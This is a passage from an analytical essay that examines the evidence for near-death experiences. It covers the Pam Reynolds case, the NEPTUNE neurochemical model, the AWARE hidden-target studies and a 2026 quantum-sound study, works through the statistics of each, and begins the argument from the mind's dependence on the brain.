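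Martial and colleagues do not settle when near-death experiences occur. They mention recordings from inside rodent neurons, which suggest that the experience is more likely to occur during the slow recovery after resuscitation than during the collapse. They also note that very similar experiences happen to people who faint, take certain drugs or narrowly avoid a car crash, and seem to be as common as the classic kind. Having such an experience therefore does not require a stopped brain.

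Pehlivanova and Greyson reply that some reports contain "time anchors". If a patient correctly describes something that happened at 3.12 and could not have learned about it later, they were presumably aware of it at 3.12. This is a good way to date an experience, but it does not show what the brain was doing at 3.12, which someone would have had to record. Relying on time anchors also makes the second step depend on the third, since an anchor is only as good as the evidence that the patient did not learn of the event in some ordinary way at another time.

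### Pam Reynolds

The most famous case is that of Pam Reynolds, an American singer who had a giant aneurysm, a bulge in a weakened artery of her brain. To repair it, her surgeon had to cool her body, stop her heart and drain the blood from her head. During this "standstill", her EEG was flat and her brainstem did not respond to loud clicks from speakers in her ears.

According to the Christian Research Institute's *Did Pam Reynolds Have a Near Death Experience?*, staff wheeled Reynolds into the operating room at 7.15 a.m. on 8 August 1991. Her experience began at 8.40 with the buzz of the bone saw, which she heard as a natural D and felt pulling her out of her body. Learn Theology, a Christian site that defends the case, lists the details that investigators confirmed. She said that the saw looked like an electric toothbrush, that someone had remarked on her small arteries, that staff shocked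 her heart twice to restart it, and that "Hotel California" was playing in the room.

The order of events matters more than any of these details. Surgeons were still opening her skull when she heard the saw, and they did not stop her heart until more than two hours later. The shocks and the song came after they had begun to warm her. All the confirmed events therefore happened while her own heart or a heart-lung machine was supplying her brain with blood. Between the saw and the shocks, her account includes a tunnel and dead relatives, which nobody can check or date. *Response to "Could Pam Reynolds Hear?"* argues that parts of her experience seem to have occurred when no brain activity was possible, but nothing in her account shows that they happened during the standstill.

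The case could still support the third step if she had no ordinary way of knowing about the saw and the arteries. Gerald Woerlee, an anaesthetist, maintains in *Rejoinder to Responses to "Could Pam Reynolds Hear?"* (2011) that she heard what was going on by normal physical processes. In The Skeptic's *An anaesthesiologist examines the Pam Reynolds story Part 2*, he explains that the drug used to put patients to sleep lasts only 5 to 15 minutes, and infers that her anaesthetist then relied on laughing gas without one of the usual stronger vapours. However, he infers this partly from her being conscious, which is what he is trying to explain.

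His general idea is still plausible. In the forearm studies, some patients followed commands under anaesthesia and later forgot them, so the unusual thing about Reynolds would be that she remembered. Earplugs would not block the sound of a saw cutting into her skull, because bone carries the vibration. The remark about her arteries is harder to explain, because the speakers filled her ear canals and played clicks at about 100 decibels.

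A high-pitched buzz might have made her think of a small electric tool, which could explain how she described the saw. She also had time to learn what it looked like, since the cardiologist Michael Sabom first interviewed her in November 1994, more than three years after the operation, according to the Psi Encyclopedia's *Pam Reynolds (Near-Death Experience)*. Nobody has shown that she saw such a saw or heard about her operation in those years, but no one recorded her story early enough to rule it out.

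### The missing dentures

Van Lommel and colleagues include a coronary care nurse's account of another well-known case in their paper. Passers-by had found a 44-year-old man unconscious in a meadow. Before inserting a breathing tube, the nurse took out the man's dentures and put them on the crash cart. It took about an hour and a half to restore an adequate heartbeat, and the man was still in a coma when he was moved to intensive care. More than a week later, the man saw the nurse on the ward and said that the nurse knew where his dentures were. He described the cart with its bottles and sliding drawer, and said he had watched the resuscitation from above.

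The patient could have perceived much of this without seeing it. He could have felt fingers taking out his dentures, and heard bottles rattle and a drawer slide. His recognising the nurse is harder to explain, though he might have known the voice or briefly opened his eyes. The staff were also compressing his chest, so some blood was reaching his brain, and nobody was recording his brain activity.

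If the nurse remembered the conversation accurately, the case is decent evidence that a man in an apparent coma was aware of his surroundings, as the patient in Liège was for twenty years. Neither case is good evidence that the patient was aware without a working brain.

### Collecting more cases

Defenders answer that there are too many such cases to explain one by one. Pehlivanova and Greyson summarise Janice Holden's analysis of 93 published accounts. In 92% of them, she found some evidence that the person's perceptions were accurate, and independent sources such as medical staff or records had confirmed about 35 cases (38%).

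Holden acknowledges that people are less likely to publish inaccurate accounts. This is a serious problem because the value of 35 confirmed cases depends on how many people tried to describe events around them. It would be remarkable if 35 out of 40 patients were right, but if several thousand tried, we would expect some to guess well, overhear something or piece it together later, and their accounts to be the ones published.

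*The veridical Near-Death Experience Scale* (2025) proposes a standard way to rate how strong each case is. Ratings would help readers ignore weak cases, but they cannot account for unpublished failures. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a target in advance and asking every survivor about it, as hidden-target tests do.

### From a silent brain to a dead one

Even if much better evidence showed that a patient had seen something while instruments detected no activity anywhere in her brain, it would not follow that experience continues after death. Most of her brain's structure must still have been intact, or she could not have recovered and remembered. Similarly, a diver who holds his breath for ten minutes shows that people can go without air for longer than most of us would guess, but not that they can go without it forever.

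The main reason to expect experience to end at death is that it seems to depend on brain activity. A clear case of experience without brain activity would weaken that reason considerably. It would make survival after death much more probable but would not establish it.

In some near-death reports, patients meet someone they believed to be alive and learn after waking that this person had already died. Pehlivanova and Greyson think these cases may bear most directly on survival after death, since the patients could hardly have expected to meet that person among the dead. This is a fair point against the idea that people see only those they hope to see.

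Coincidence is harder to exclude. About 40% of the accounts in the University of Virginia's large database include meetings with dead people. Among that many meetings, a few might well involve an elderly relative whose death the patient had not yet heard about. To tell whether this happens more often than we should expect by chance, we would need to know how often patients meet someone they correctly believe is alive, but nobody is likely to publish those cases as evidence. Patients have also described strangers whom they later identified as dead relatives, but seeing a photograph can change how someone remembers a face.

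### NEPTUNE

Even a sceptic about survival has to explain why people have these experiences. Martial and colleagues combined about 300 papers into a model called NEPTUNE, short for Neurophysiological Evolutionary Psychological Theory Understanding Near-death Experience. It deals mainly with cardiac arrest, and goes roughly like this:

1. The heart stops, so oxygen falls, carbon dioxide rises and the brain becomes more acidic.
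2. Cells run short of fuel and can no longer keep their electrical charge steady, which makes neurons fire too easily.
3. The overactive neurons release large amounts of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between them. The processes that normally clear these chemicals away also need fuel, so they build up.
4. Different neurotransmitters produce different parts of the experience.

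| Part of the experience | Proposed cause | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | Serotonin acting on 1A receptors; endorphins; GABA | Serotonin rose 100- to 200-fold in suffocating rats |
| Vivid visions | Serotonin acting on 2A receptors; dopamine | DMT acts on 2A receptors and causes similar experiences |
| A sense of being more real than life | Dopamine | Dopamine rose more than sevenfold within a minute in suffocating rats |
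| A lasting memory | Noradrenaline, acetylcholine, glutamate | Noradrenaline repeatedly strengthened new memories in experiments |
| Leaving the body | Disturbance where the temporal and parietal lobes meet | Electrical stimulation there can produce related illusions |

The model also addresses why only some people have the experience. Those who do are more likely to daydream or feel detached from themselves, and to have elements of REM sleep intrude while they are awake. According to the model, the calm and stillness may come from an ancient defence also found in animals that play dead when they cannot escape a predator.

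That last suggestion is the least secure. Delgado-Ron (2026), in *Reappraising the claims of evolutionary continuity between thanatosis and near-death experiences*, objects that we can learn about near-death experiences only through language, and that nobody has confirmed that animals have them. He thinks a better human counterpart of playing dead is the way people sometimes freeze during an assault.

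The chemistry has more support, but most of it is indirect. Studies in rats cannot establish whether the animals felt at peace, and people who take DMT have a normal blood supply. Martial and colleagues call the model theoretical and say they do not know which of its processes are necessary or sufficient. Nobody has shown that any of these processes happened in a particular patient who reported a particular experience. The model does give us a reason to think that a failing brain could produce peace, visions and a vivid memory. If it could, we should expect some survivors to report these whether or not anyone's experience continues after death, so their reports are little evidence that it does.

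### The Virginia critique

Greyson and Marieta Pehlivanova published a detailed reply to the NEPTUNE model in *Psychology of Consciousness*. They called it "an admirable strategy", according to Johnson, but accused its makers of leaving out evidence against it. UVA Health's *New Model Fails to Explain Near-Death Experiences, Scientists Say* summarises their case, and Pehlivanova and Greyson's chapter makes several of the same points.

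Their best objection concerns out-of-body experiences. When surgeons stimulate the brain where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, patients may feel detached from their bodies, but they still see the room from where they are lying and know the feeling is an illusion. People with near-death experiences say they moved around the room and looked down at themselves, and they insist it was real. Martial and colleagues concede that the two experiences do not match exactly. They suggest that stimulating one small area does not reproduce the large release of neurotransmitters that would accompany it in a dying brain, which is possible but untested.

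Greyson and Pehlivanova also question the link with epilepsy. In a study of 100 patients with seizures in the temporal lobe, none had an experience that met the standard criteria for being mystical. Seven had a vague loss of awareness of their bodies. Only one seemed to leave her body and see it, and her brain damage was outside the temporal lobe.

The evidence on blood gases is more mixed. In two studies they cite, patients with near-death experiences had the same amount of carbon dioxide as other patients, or less. But Zalika Klemenc-Ketis and colleagues found in 2010 that patients with more carbon dioxide had more near-death experiences.

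A weaker argument is that neurological hallucinations usually involve a single sense, whereas people near death may see, hear, smell and touch the dead. But the brain also combines the senses in ordinary dreams, without any emergency. The two critics are right that such dreams usually fade and seldom change anyone's life, but a surge of stress hormones and the danger of dying could well make an experience more memorable.

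Their objections expose real gaps in NEPTUNE but do not show that something other than the brain fills them. If the model is wrong about carbon dioxide, serotonin and the temporal lobe, some other brain process might still be responsible. Greyson and Pehlivanova therefore rely heavily on reports of accurate perception during unconsciousness, which no brain chemistry would explain if the perceptions were genuine.

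### Letters to the editor

NEPTUNE first appeared in *Nature Reviews Neurology*, which also published several exchanges about it. In 2025, Greg O'Grady and Chris Varghese objected that neuroscience alone could not account for experiences during "absent cortical activity". In *Reply to 'Limitations of neurocentric models for near-death experiences'*, Martial, Fritz and colleagues (2025) answered that people often infer this absence from a silent EEG, which can miss deep activity. They agreed that some patients might perceive real events, but thought it more plausible that these patients were covertly aware, as some are under anaesthesia. On this view, accurate reports from the operating table would be evidence that a patient's brain was working when others thought the patient was unconscious.

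The neurologist Birk Engmann criticized the model from the opposite side, with no wish to bring in the soul. He thought the model was unoriginal and that near-death experiences were too varied for a neat chemical explanation. In *Reply to 'Perils and pitfalls of near-death experience research'* (2025), the NEPTUNE team agreed that the experiences vary, and said this made standard questionnaires more necessary. They chose cardiac arrest because it was the clearest place to start.

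The 2026 exchange was partly about what to call these experiences. Parnia, Post and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and standards for the study of death and recalled experiences*, had proposed replacing "near-death experience" with "recalled experience of death". They argued that brain cells die over hours or days after blood flow stops, and that many survivors had entered a grey zone in which doctors would once have declared them dead. To count, an experience would need a relation with death, a sense of transcendence, a feeling that words cannot describe it, and positive effects on the person's life. It would also have to lack features of dreams, delirium and delusions, and the person must have lost consciousness through severe illness.

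Parnia's group renewed the proposal in a letter about NEPTUNE and argued that the similarities between near-death experiences and drug experiences came from superficial overlaps in wording. In *Reply to 'Recalled experiences of death'*, Fritz, Martial and colleagues (2026) answered that they had compared whole accounts, not selected keywords. They rejected the new name because death is irreversible, whereas everyone who reports such an experience was in a state that doctors could reverse.

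The objection to the name is right, because if brain cells live on for hours, that is a reason to say that these patients had not yet died rather than that they remember death. Parnia's group has a better reason for wanting a narrower category, since an experience during a long cardiac arrest may have little in common with one during a near-miss on the road. But a definition that requires positive effects excludes distressing experiences, as Karo points out. And if researchers leave out every account that resembles a dream, they cannot use the remaining accounts to show that these experiences are nothing like dreams. Evrard and colleagues also found too little evidence that "authentic" experiences share a common core.

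The letter from Parnia's group also suggested that a severe lack of blood might activate dormant pathways in the brain. Fritz and colleagues replied that nobody has found such pathways in humans or animals. Any such pathways would be part of the brain, so a person could believe in them, insist on the term "recalled experience of death" and still expect experience to end when the brain stops working.

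### What would settle it

To establish the third step, defenders of a non-physical explanation would need patients to identify things they could not have heard, felt or guessed. Staff would have to record each description before the patient had talked to anyone about the resuscitation, and count the wrong answers along with the right ones. To establish the second step as well, they would need recordings showing that the brain was inactive at the moment of the event the patient described. A scalp EEG might not be enough, because it can miss some brain activity. To establish survival after death, they would still need information that only someone irreversibly dead could have supplied.

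Martial's study in the resuscitation room could provide some of this evidence for either side. Her team is also filming the patients, so it can compare what survivors remember with what happened and when.

Supporters of NEPTUNE would need to predict who will have an experience, and what kind, from measurements made before anyone asks. They might be able to do some of this with ordinary hospital records. Certain antipsychotic and antidepressant drugs block the 2A receptors that, according to the model, produce visions. If the model is right, patients who were already taking these drugs when their hearts stopped should report fewer visions than similar patients who were not, though perhaps just as much peace. If they report just as many visions, that part of the model is probably wrong.

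Success would give us good reason to attribute near-death experiences to the brain, and would deprive believers in survival of one of their favourite kinds of evidence. It would not count against isolated survival, because isolated survival does not imply that anyone would return to report an experience.

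## Tests with hidden images and sounds

When a survivor correctly describes their own resuscitation, nobody can calculate the odds of being right by luck, because nobody decided beforehand what the survivor would have to describe. Hidden-target tests are meant to fix this. Researchers put a picture where only someone looking down from near the ceiling could see it, or play particular sounds while the patient is unconscious, and later ask every survivor what the picture or sounds were. The researchers know the right answer and the odds of guessing it.

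Pictures and sounds test different claims. A patient lying in bed cannot see a picture that faces the ceiling. If the patient described it correctly without being told about it or guessing, they would have got the information in a way that brain science cannot explain. A sound reaches the patient's ears in the ordinary way, so a patient who remembers it was probably hearing at the time. Such a memory is good evidence of hidden awareness, but also of a working brain.

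Even a correct description of a hidden picture would not show that the patient's brain was inactive at the time, let alone that experience continues after death. A failure to describe the picture is also ambiguous, because a patient absorbed in seeing a tunnel and a light had no reason to look at it.

### A thousand shelves

*AWARE—AWAreness during REsuscitation* (Parnia, Spearpoint and colleagues, 2014) describes a large test of this kind. Between 2008 and 2012, 15 hospitals in the United States, Britain and Austria put up about 1,000 shelves in places where staff expected to resuscitate people. Each shelf had a picture on top, such as a religious symbol, an animal or a newspaper headline. A triangle on the underside allowed the researchers to recognise patients who had merely looked up from the bed. To test hearing, the team asked staff in a pilot phase to name three cities or colours during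 resuscitation, but dropped this because the staff found it impractical.

The hospitals recorded 2,060 cardiac arrests. Of the 330 patients who survived to leave hospital, the team interviewed 140, and 101 of these completed a second, longer interview. Nine had had a near-death experience, and two of the nine remembered seeing and hearing their own resuscitation.

Neither of those two patients had been near a shelf. Only 22% of the arrests took place in areas with shelves, so the chance that both patients would be elsewhere was 0.78 × 0.78, or about 61%. After four years, the study had been unable to test anyone who claimed to have looked down on the room.

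The team had one more account of accurate perception, from a 57-year-old man. He remembered hearing an automated voice say "shock the patient" and then looking down from a corner of the room at a nurse and a heavily built, bald man in blue scrubs. Medical records confirmed that staff had used an automated defibrillator and that the man he identified had been there. But the patient had met this man again the next day, before any interview, and said he did not know whether the voice had been real. The other patient was too ill for a follow-up interview.

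Parnia's team estimated that he had been aware for up to three minutes, because this kind of defibrillator requires at least two minutes of chest compressions between shocks. But that is an estimate of how long the arrest lasted, and he could have heard and seen everything he described in a few seconds. They called his awareness "perplexing" because they thought that chest compressions push too little blood to the brain to restore its electrical activity, a view their next study gave them reason to reconsider.

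### Tablets and headphones

In AWARE II, when someone's heart stopped, researchers hurried to the bedside with a tablet computer, headphones, an EEG and a sensor for oxygen in the brain. The tablet displayed a target picture above the patient's head, and the headphones played the words "apple, pear, banana" every five minutes, according to Freethink's *Study finds CPR patients may frequently have near-death experiences*. The researchers planned to include 900 to 1,500 patients, according to the Health Research Authority's summary, *AWARE II*. In *AWAreness during REsuscitation*, Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues (2023) report on the 567 they reached, at 25 sites.

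| | AWARE | AWARE II |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests | 2,060 | 567 |
| Survivors | 330 (16%) | 53 (9%) |
| Interviewed | 140 | 28 |
| Remembered something from the time | 55 | 11 |
| Near-death experience | 9 of 101 | 6 of 28 |
| Identified the picture | None | None |
| Identified the sounds | Not tested | 1 |

Parnia's group calls the six near-death experiences "recalled experiences of death". Three patients remembered something more like a dream, two remembered coming round during chest compressions, and two remembered coming round afterwards. These total 13, so some of the 11 patients must have had more than one kind of memory. The team also collected accounts from 126 people who had survived cardiac arrests in the community. These accounts were similar, except that some people had delusions in which they misinterpreted their medical treatment.

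Parnia and colleagues say that one patient identified the sounds, but it is unclear whether the patient remembered hearing them. ScienceAlert reports that none of the 28 said they had heard the sounds. The Psi Encyclopedia's *AWARE NDE Studies* says the same, although it also mentions a 2019 interim report in which one of 21 survivors had recalled them correctly. These accounts would be consistent if the patient had no memory of the words but picked the right fruits when asked to guess. That could easily be luck, because apples, pears and bananas are among the first fruits that many people think of. If the patient did hear the words, the headphones are enough to explain how.

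### Brain waves during chest compressions

AWARE II also recorded patients' brain activity during cardiac arrest. The team obtained readable EEGs from 53 of the 567 patients (not the same people as the 53 survivors). Almost half of these traces were flat. About half contained some nearly normal activity, in some cases 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation, even though the oxygen level in the patients' brains averaged only 43% (the normal range is 60 to 80%). Parnia and colleagues suggest that this activity may be a marker of consciousness and of near-death experiences.

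Only two of the 28 survivors interviewed had EEG data, and neither remembered anything, so the study matched no report to any recording. Greyson and van Lommel (2024) point this out in *AWAreness during REsuscitation and EEG activity* and conclude that the EEG activity is probably not a marker of conscious experience. That conclusion goes too far. Of the 28 survivors, 17 had no memories, so two picked at random would both have had none about 36% of the time, regardless of their brain activity. Two patients are too few to show whether the activity accompanies experience.

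Greyson and van Lommel also doubt that the team could separate brain activity from muscle activity and the effects of the resuscitation. Agudo, Fulco and Rivas (2024), in *Comments on the Results of the AWARE II Study*, note that the team took its measurements during brief pauses in chest compressions, which should have avoided the worst interference from movement. Some of the activity was delta waves, the slow waves of deep sleep, which are compatible with consciousness but poor evidence for it.

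If even some of these waves came from the brain, they weaken the argument that Parnia's team made about the man with the defibrillator. He may have been aware during chest compressions because his brain was partly working.

### What 28 interviews can show

In two large studies, no patient correctly described a hidden picture. How strongly this supports sceptics depends on how likely the same result would have been if some patients really could see the room from above.

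The two AWARE patients who remembered seeing and hearing their resuscitation made up 2% of those who completed the second interview. Suppose that 2% of all survivors have accurate visual awareness of this kind. Among 28 survivors, we should expect 28 × 0.02 = 0.56 cases, and the chance of finding none is:

**0.98²⁸ ≈ 0.57**

AWARE II would therefore have had a 57% chance of finding nobody even if the ability were real. If the ability does not exist, the study was certain to find nobody, leaving aside lucky guesses. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.57, which would lower a 0.5 probability that the ability exists to about 0.36.

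Even this overstates the test's sensitivity. The researchers used the tablet and headphones with only 365 of the 567 patients, according to ScienceAlert. If the survivors were typical, only about 18 of the 28 had a picture above them, and the chance of finding nobody rises to about 70%. It rises further if some people who look down don't notice the tablet or later forget it.

AWARE II does count against the claim that many survivors can see the room from above. If 10% of survivors could do so and would notice the picture, and a picture was displayed for all 28, the chance that none of them would have seen it is only about 5%. The result gives hardly any reason to doubt that the ability exists but is rare.

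If the rate is 2%, researchers would need to interview 149 survivors who had a picture above them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. AWARE II had one interview for every 20 cardiac arrests, so this would take about 3,000 arrests. With AWARE's fixed shelves, it would take about 10,000, because most patients were not near one.

### Apple, pear, banana

Researchers can interview a larger share of patients if they study people whose circulation surgeons deliberately stop under deep cooling. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* reports a trial run of the AWARE II method in 36 such patients, whose temperature fell to an average of about 20 °C. A tablet showed one of ten pictures, and headphones began repeating the names of the same three fruits five minutes after the circulation stopped. The researchers interviewed 35 of the 36 patients, typically six days after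 the operation.

None of the 35 patients remembered the picture or the words. The researchers then asked them to name the first three fruits that came to mind when they thought about their time unconscious. Three said apple, pear and banana. The researchers suggest that these patients may have learned the words implicitly, meaning they took them in without remembering doing so. Earlier studies found signs of implicit learning in 2 to 12% of patients under ordinary anaesthesia, so this explanation is possible.

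But the study had no control group. To know whether three is a lot, we need to know how many people would name these fruits if they had never heard the recording:

| People who name these three fruits anyway | Expected among 35 | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | 2.9 | 57% |
| 1 in 20 | 1.8 | 25% |
| 1 in 50 | 0.7 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.35 | 0.5% |

If one person in 12 gives this answer unprompted, we should expect three hits, but if only one in 100 does, the result is remarkable. Researchers could find out in an afternoon by asking a few hundred people who had just had some other operation to name three fruits. The study's researchers concede that the hits may reflect how common the fruits are. There were also problems with the tablet in seven of the 36 operations, so some patients may never have heard the words.

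The brain recordings do not help much. Only nine patients had a usable EEG, and three of these had delta waves while their circulation was stopped. One of the three named the right fruits, but since a third of the nine had such waves, a single match could easily be chance. The other two patients who named the fruits had no usable recording, and neither did the three who remembered something else. One of those three recalled a conversation with God about "whether to go to the bad place or good place".

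The study was more encouraging as a test of the method. Surgeons know in advance when the circulation will stop, so researchers have time to attach the electrodes and check that they work. In the five minutes before it stopped, cooling and anaesthesia had already flattened the EEG in eight of the nine patients. A correct description of a picture shown while the EEG was flat would be much harder to explain than one from a hurried resuscitation on a ward.

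### Sounds chosen by a quantum computer

Escolà-Gascón, Drinkwater and colleagues (2026) report much more striking results in *Quantum evidence of nonlocal consciousness during clinical death*. They worked with 13 hospitals in Britain and Spain that monitored about 15,000 patients at high risk of cardiac arrest. Of these, 2,418 had an arrest, 677 survived and 142 took the test.

A laptop in the room played up to five sounds for 20 seconds each, starting two minutes into the arrest. After recovering, the patient listened to ten sounds, five of which the laptop had played, and said which they thought they had heard during the arrest. They scored a point for each correct answer, so someone guessing would average 5 out of 10.

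A quantum computer determined which sounds the laptop played. Each of its basic units, called qubits, gives a 0 or a 1 when measured, and the laptop played the sound if the result was 1. In two of the three groups, the qubits were entangled, meaning their results were linked more closely than classical physics allows.

| Group | Patients | Sounds | Qubits | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | Natural, such as waves, rain and birdsong | Entangled | 6.68 |
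| B | 49 | Newly composed melodies | Entangled | 6.00 |
| C | 46 | Newly composed melodies | Not entangled | 4.94 |

Chance is a very poor explanation of these scores. Escolà-Gascón and colleagues infer that the patients got information without using their senses, and that entanglement made this possible. There are several more ordinary possible explanations.

Some patients may simply have heard the sounds, because a loudspeaker played them during resuscitation, when some blood reaches the brain. The selection of participants makes this more likely. The protocol gave the memory test to survivors who reported some form of near-death experience, and people who remember something from their arrest are the ones most likely to have been partly conscious during it. The 142 participants are 21% of the survivors, close to the proportion who report such experiences in other studies.

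The team measured oxygen in the patients' brains, and the readings averaged only about 15%, far below those in AWARE II. Patients in groups A and B with lower readings tended to score higher, the opposite of what we would expect if they were hearing normally. However, the sensor was on the forehead and measured only the front of the brain, while hearing relies mainly on the temporal lobes at the sides. The team did not record EEG systematically because several hospitals said the equipment could get in the way of resuscitation, so nobody knows whether these patients' brains had any electrical activity.

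Hearing also cannot explain all of the results. Groups B and C both heard new melodies from a loudspeaker, and the team selected both groups in the same way, yet group B scored about a point higher. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance.

The computer chose the sounds for group C at random. For group B, the team started from an entangled state in which all ten qubits give the same result, so the sequence would have been all ones or all zeros. The team added random rotations to break this up but wanted some pattern to remain. A pattern could raise scores even if no one perceived anything.

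Suppose patients tend to say yes, and claim to recognise 70% of the sounds whether or not they were played. If five of the ten had been played, this tendency would not help, because they would average 3.5 points for the played sounds and 1.5 for the others, a total of 5. If eight had been played, they would average 6.2. A tendency to say yes therefore raises the average score only if the entangled qubits gave more ones than zeros overall.

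The paper's description of the procedure makes this hard to check. It says that five of the ten sounds had been played, but also that each qubit determined whether a sound was played. If each qubit acted like a fair coin toss, exactly five sounds would be played only about a quarter of the time, so the team must either have fixed the number somehow or let it vary.

Even if five sounds were always played, scores could depend on how patients' answers changed over the test. Patients who grew more doubtful might say yes to 70% of the first five sounds but only 30% of the last five. If the played sounds came first, these patients would average 7 correct answers out of 10 without having heard anything. If the order was random, they would average 5, much like group C.

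Escolà-Gascón and colleagues could test this by adding a group whose sequences had the same patterns but came from an ordinary computer. Without that group, they have only compared patterned sequences with random ones, and cannot tell whether entanglement made any difference. They agree that the sounds themselves were not quantum. Once the quantum computer had produced its list of ones and zeros, the list was ordinary information, and a laptop would play the same sounds from an identical list produced any other way.

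The team worried that patients might confuse natural sounds with ones they knew from elsewhere, such as waves from a holiday, so group B heard melodies that nobody had heard before. But the team then argued that false memories would have made group B score *higher* than group A, and tested only for that. Because group A scored higher, they reported a probability of about 1 and concluded that false memories had not affected the results.

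This test checks for a difference in the wrong direction. If familiar sounds are easier to misremember, the problem should show up in group A. A standard test for a difference in either direction gives a probability of about 0.03, before correcting for multiple comparisons. The five sounds that had not been played are a better safeguard, because someone who falsely remembers all ten still scores only 5. But this works only if the played and unplayed sounds are equally tempting. People may pick birdsong and gentle waves because they associate them with a peaceful near-death experience. The team needed a control group of survivors who took the same test without having been played any sounds.

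The patients and doctors were not supposed to know who was in which group, but anyone in the room could hear whether the laptop was playing birdsong or a melody. Someone might later have mentioned it to the patient. The hospitals took part anonymously, which makes it harder for outsiders to check what happened.

Despite the title of their paper, Escolà-Gascón and colleagues concede that "alternative non-quantum mechanisms capable of producing comparable structure cannot be excluded", and they say they make no scientific claim about life after death. They describe the findings of AWARE II as anomalous until an independent team has replicated them, and it is reasonable to apply the same standard to their own findings. Some patients in their study may well have heard sounds when they seemed to be unconscious. But the study gives little reason to think that they perceived anything without their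 ears, because it did not block their hearing or record their brain activity.

### A trial both sides could accept

A better trial would give people who believe that patients can see from the ceiling a fair chance to prove it, and give sceptics no easy way to explain a success. It might go like this:

1. A tablet above the bed faces the ceiling, close to the patient's body, where people who report leaving their bodies often say they were looking. Staff check that no reflection makes the screen visible from below.
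2. Software picks a picture at random from a set of 100 bold, very different pictures, and changes it every two minutes. It keeps a sealed, timed record. Nobody in the hospital can see the screen or the record.
3. Headphones play three words, which the software picks at random from many sets. A random half of the patients hear nothing, so that the researchers can find out how often people guess the words.
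4. An EEG and an oxygen sensor run on the same clock as the tablet. If a patient describes a picture, the researchers can look up when it was on the screen and what the brain was doing at the time.
5. An interviewer who does not know the answers questions every survivor who is well enough, as early as possible and on video. The first question is whether they saw the room from above. Only then does the interviewer ask about a picture.
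6. Judges who do not know which pictures the patient was shown match each description to one of the 100.
7. The researchers publish the scoring rules before they start and every result when they finish, including technical failures.

The question about seeing the room from above matters because these are the patients for whom a miss means something. The trial should continue until a fixed number of them, say ten, have taken the test. For simplicity, suppose that each describes a single picture and that the judges check it against the one on the screen at the time the patient seems to be describing. Someone who is guessing then has about a 1% chance of a hit. A believer might reasonably say that someone who really is looking down has a 50% chance of noticing the picture and remembering it. The possible results would then be:

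| Hits among ten patients | Probability if they are guessing | Probability if they can see it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 3 or more | 0.01% | 95% |

Getting no hits would be about 900 times as likely if the patients were guessing than if they could see, while three or more hits would be thousands of times as likely if they could see. Only a result of one or two hits would be hard to interpret. If the judges could accept any picture shown during a long resuscitation, a guess would be more likely to count as a hit, and the researchers would have to recalculate the first column before starting.

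Believers would need to commit to a figure like 50% in advance. They might reasonably object that people who are out of their bodies have more important things to look at than a tablet, but a lower figure would just mean testing more patients. However, someone who thinks that patients would practically never notice the picture cannot also rely on accounts in which they noticed dentures or a bald man's hat.

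Sceptics would also have to commit to accepting certain results. If three patients correctly described the hidden pictures, and the video and records showed no leak, sceptics should accept that something beyond the known senses was involved and help to repeat the trial. If the patients' EEGs were also flat while the pictures were displayed, sceptics would have to take seriously the possibility that the patients were conscious without a working cortex.

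The main obstacle is the number of patients needed. If 2% of survivors say that they saw the room from above, finding ten of them would take about 500 interviews. At AWARE II's interview rate, that would require about 10,000 cardiac arrests, 18 times as many as the study included. At least 350,000 people have a cardiac arrest in the United States every year, which is enough, but a research team would have to reach each patient within minutes. Operations under deep cooling would provide nearly one interview per patient and much better brain recordings. But none of the three patients with memories in the 2025 study described looking down on the operating table, so it might take even longer to find ten who did.

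## The argument from the mind's dependence on the brain

Critics of survival do not have to wait for a trial like that, because they think ordinary medicine already provides strong evidence. Their main argument has four steps:

1. Injuries, drugs and stimulation of the brain change or remove particular mental capacities.
2. The best explanation is that brain activity produces experience, or that experience simply is brain activity.
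3. Death ends that activity for good.
4. So a person's experience ends for good at death.

The argument does not require materialism, the view that the mind is physical. Gennaro and Fishman (2015), in *The Argument from Brain Damage Vindicated*, defend only what they call the dependence thesis, that nobody can have experiences without a working brain. Many dualists accept this. Property dualists, for example, think that experiences depend on brains but have features that physics cannot capture.

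### What changes when the brain changes

People have always known that a blow to the head can wipe out memory or consciousness. Narrower losses, in which someone loses one ability but keeps others very like it, are more informative:

| What happens in the brain | What changes |
|---|---|
| Damage to an area that processes faces | The person sees a face but cannot tell whose it is |
| Damage to an area that processes visual motion | The person sees still objects but not movement |
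| Damage to a small area towards the back of the left hemisphere | The person cannot name tools but can name other things |
| Damage to the hippocampus and nearby structures | The person cannot remember new facts and events |
| Damage to the insula | The person may no longer feel disgust or notice it in others |
| A seizure | The person may smell something, hear a piece of music or have déjà vu, depending on where it occurs |

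Most of these examples come from Gennaro and Fishman. The tools example is from The Secular Frontier's *The Myth of an Afterlife Chapter 10* (2022), which quotes a chapter by Fishman and the philosophical writer Keith Augustine. The seizures example is from a neurologist writing on The NESS, a sceptics' website.

Some brain injuries seem to remove experience while leaving part of the ability that usually goes with it. After damage to the primary visual cortex, people with blindsight can tell objects apart better than chance while insisting that they do not see them. Researchers can also use magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the normal function of an area in a healthy brain. Because they choose when and where to do this, it is hard to argue that a third factor causes both the change in the brain and the change in the mind.

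Augustine and Fishman borrow a method from John Stuart Mill. Nobody can remove the moon to see what happens to the tides, but people can observe that the tides are higher when it is closer. Similarly, mental abilities grow as a child's brain matures and shrink as Alzheimer's disease destroys the connections between neurons.

All this evidence comes from people whose brains still worked well enough to show what they had lost, such as a woman who can say that she cannot see movement. Nobody could report a total loss, so the argument infers it from partial ones. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, who took psychical research seriously and once led the Society for Psychical Research, made this inference in 1925 and wrote that it "seems only too obvious" (quoted in Augustine, 2022, *How Not To Do Survival Research*). He reasoned that partial, temporary destruction of the body takes away part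 of our mental life, and that at death this destruction is complete and permanent.

### One stream of experience or two

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Both halves can still receive information from the senses and control the body, unlike the isolated tissue left by a hemispherotomy. Each half receives visual information mainly from the opposite side of the visual field and controls mainly the opposite hand, and the left half usually controls speech.

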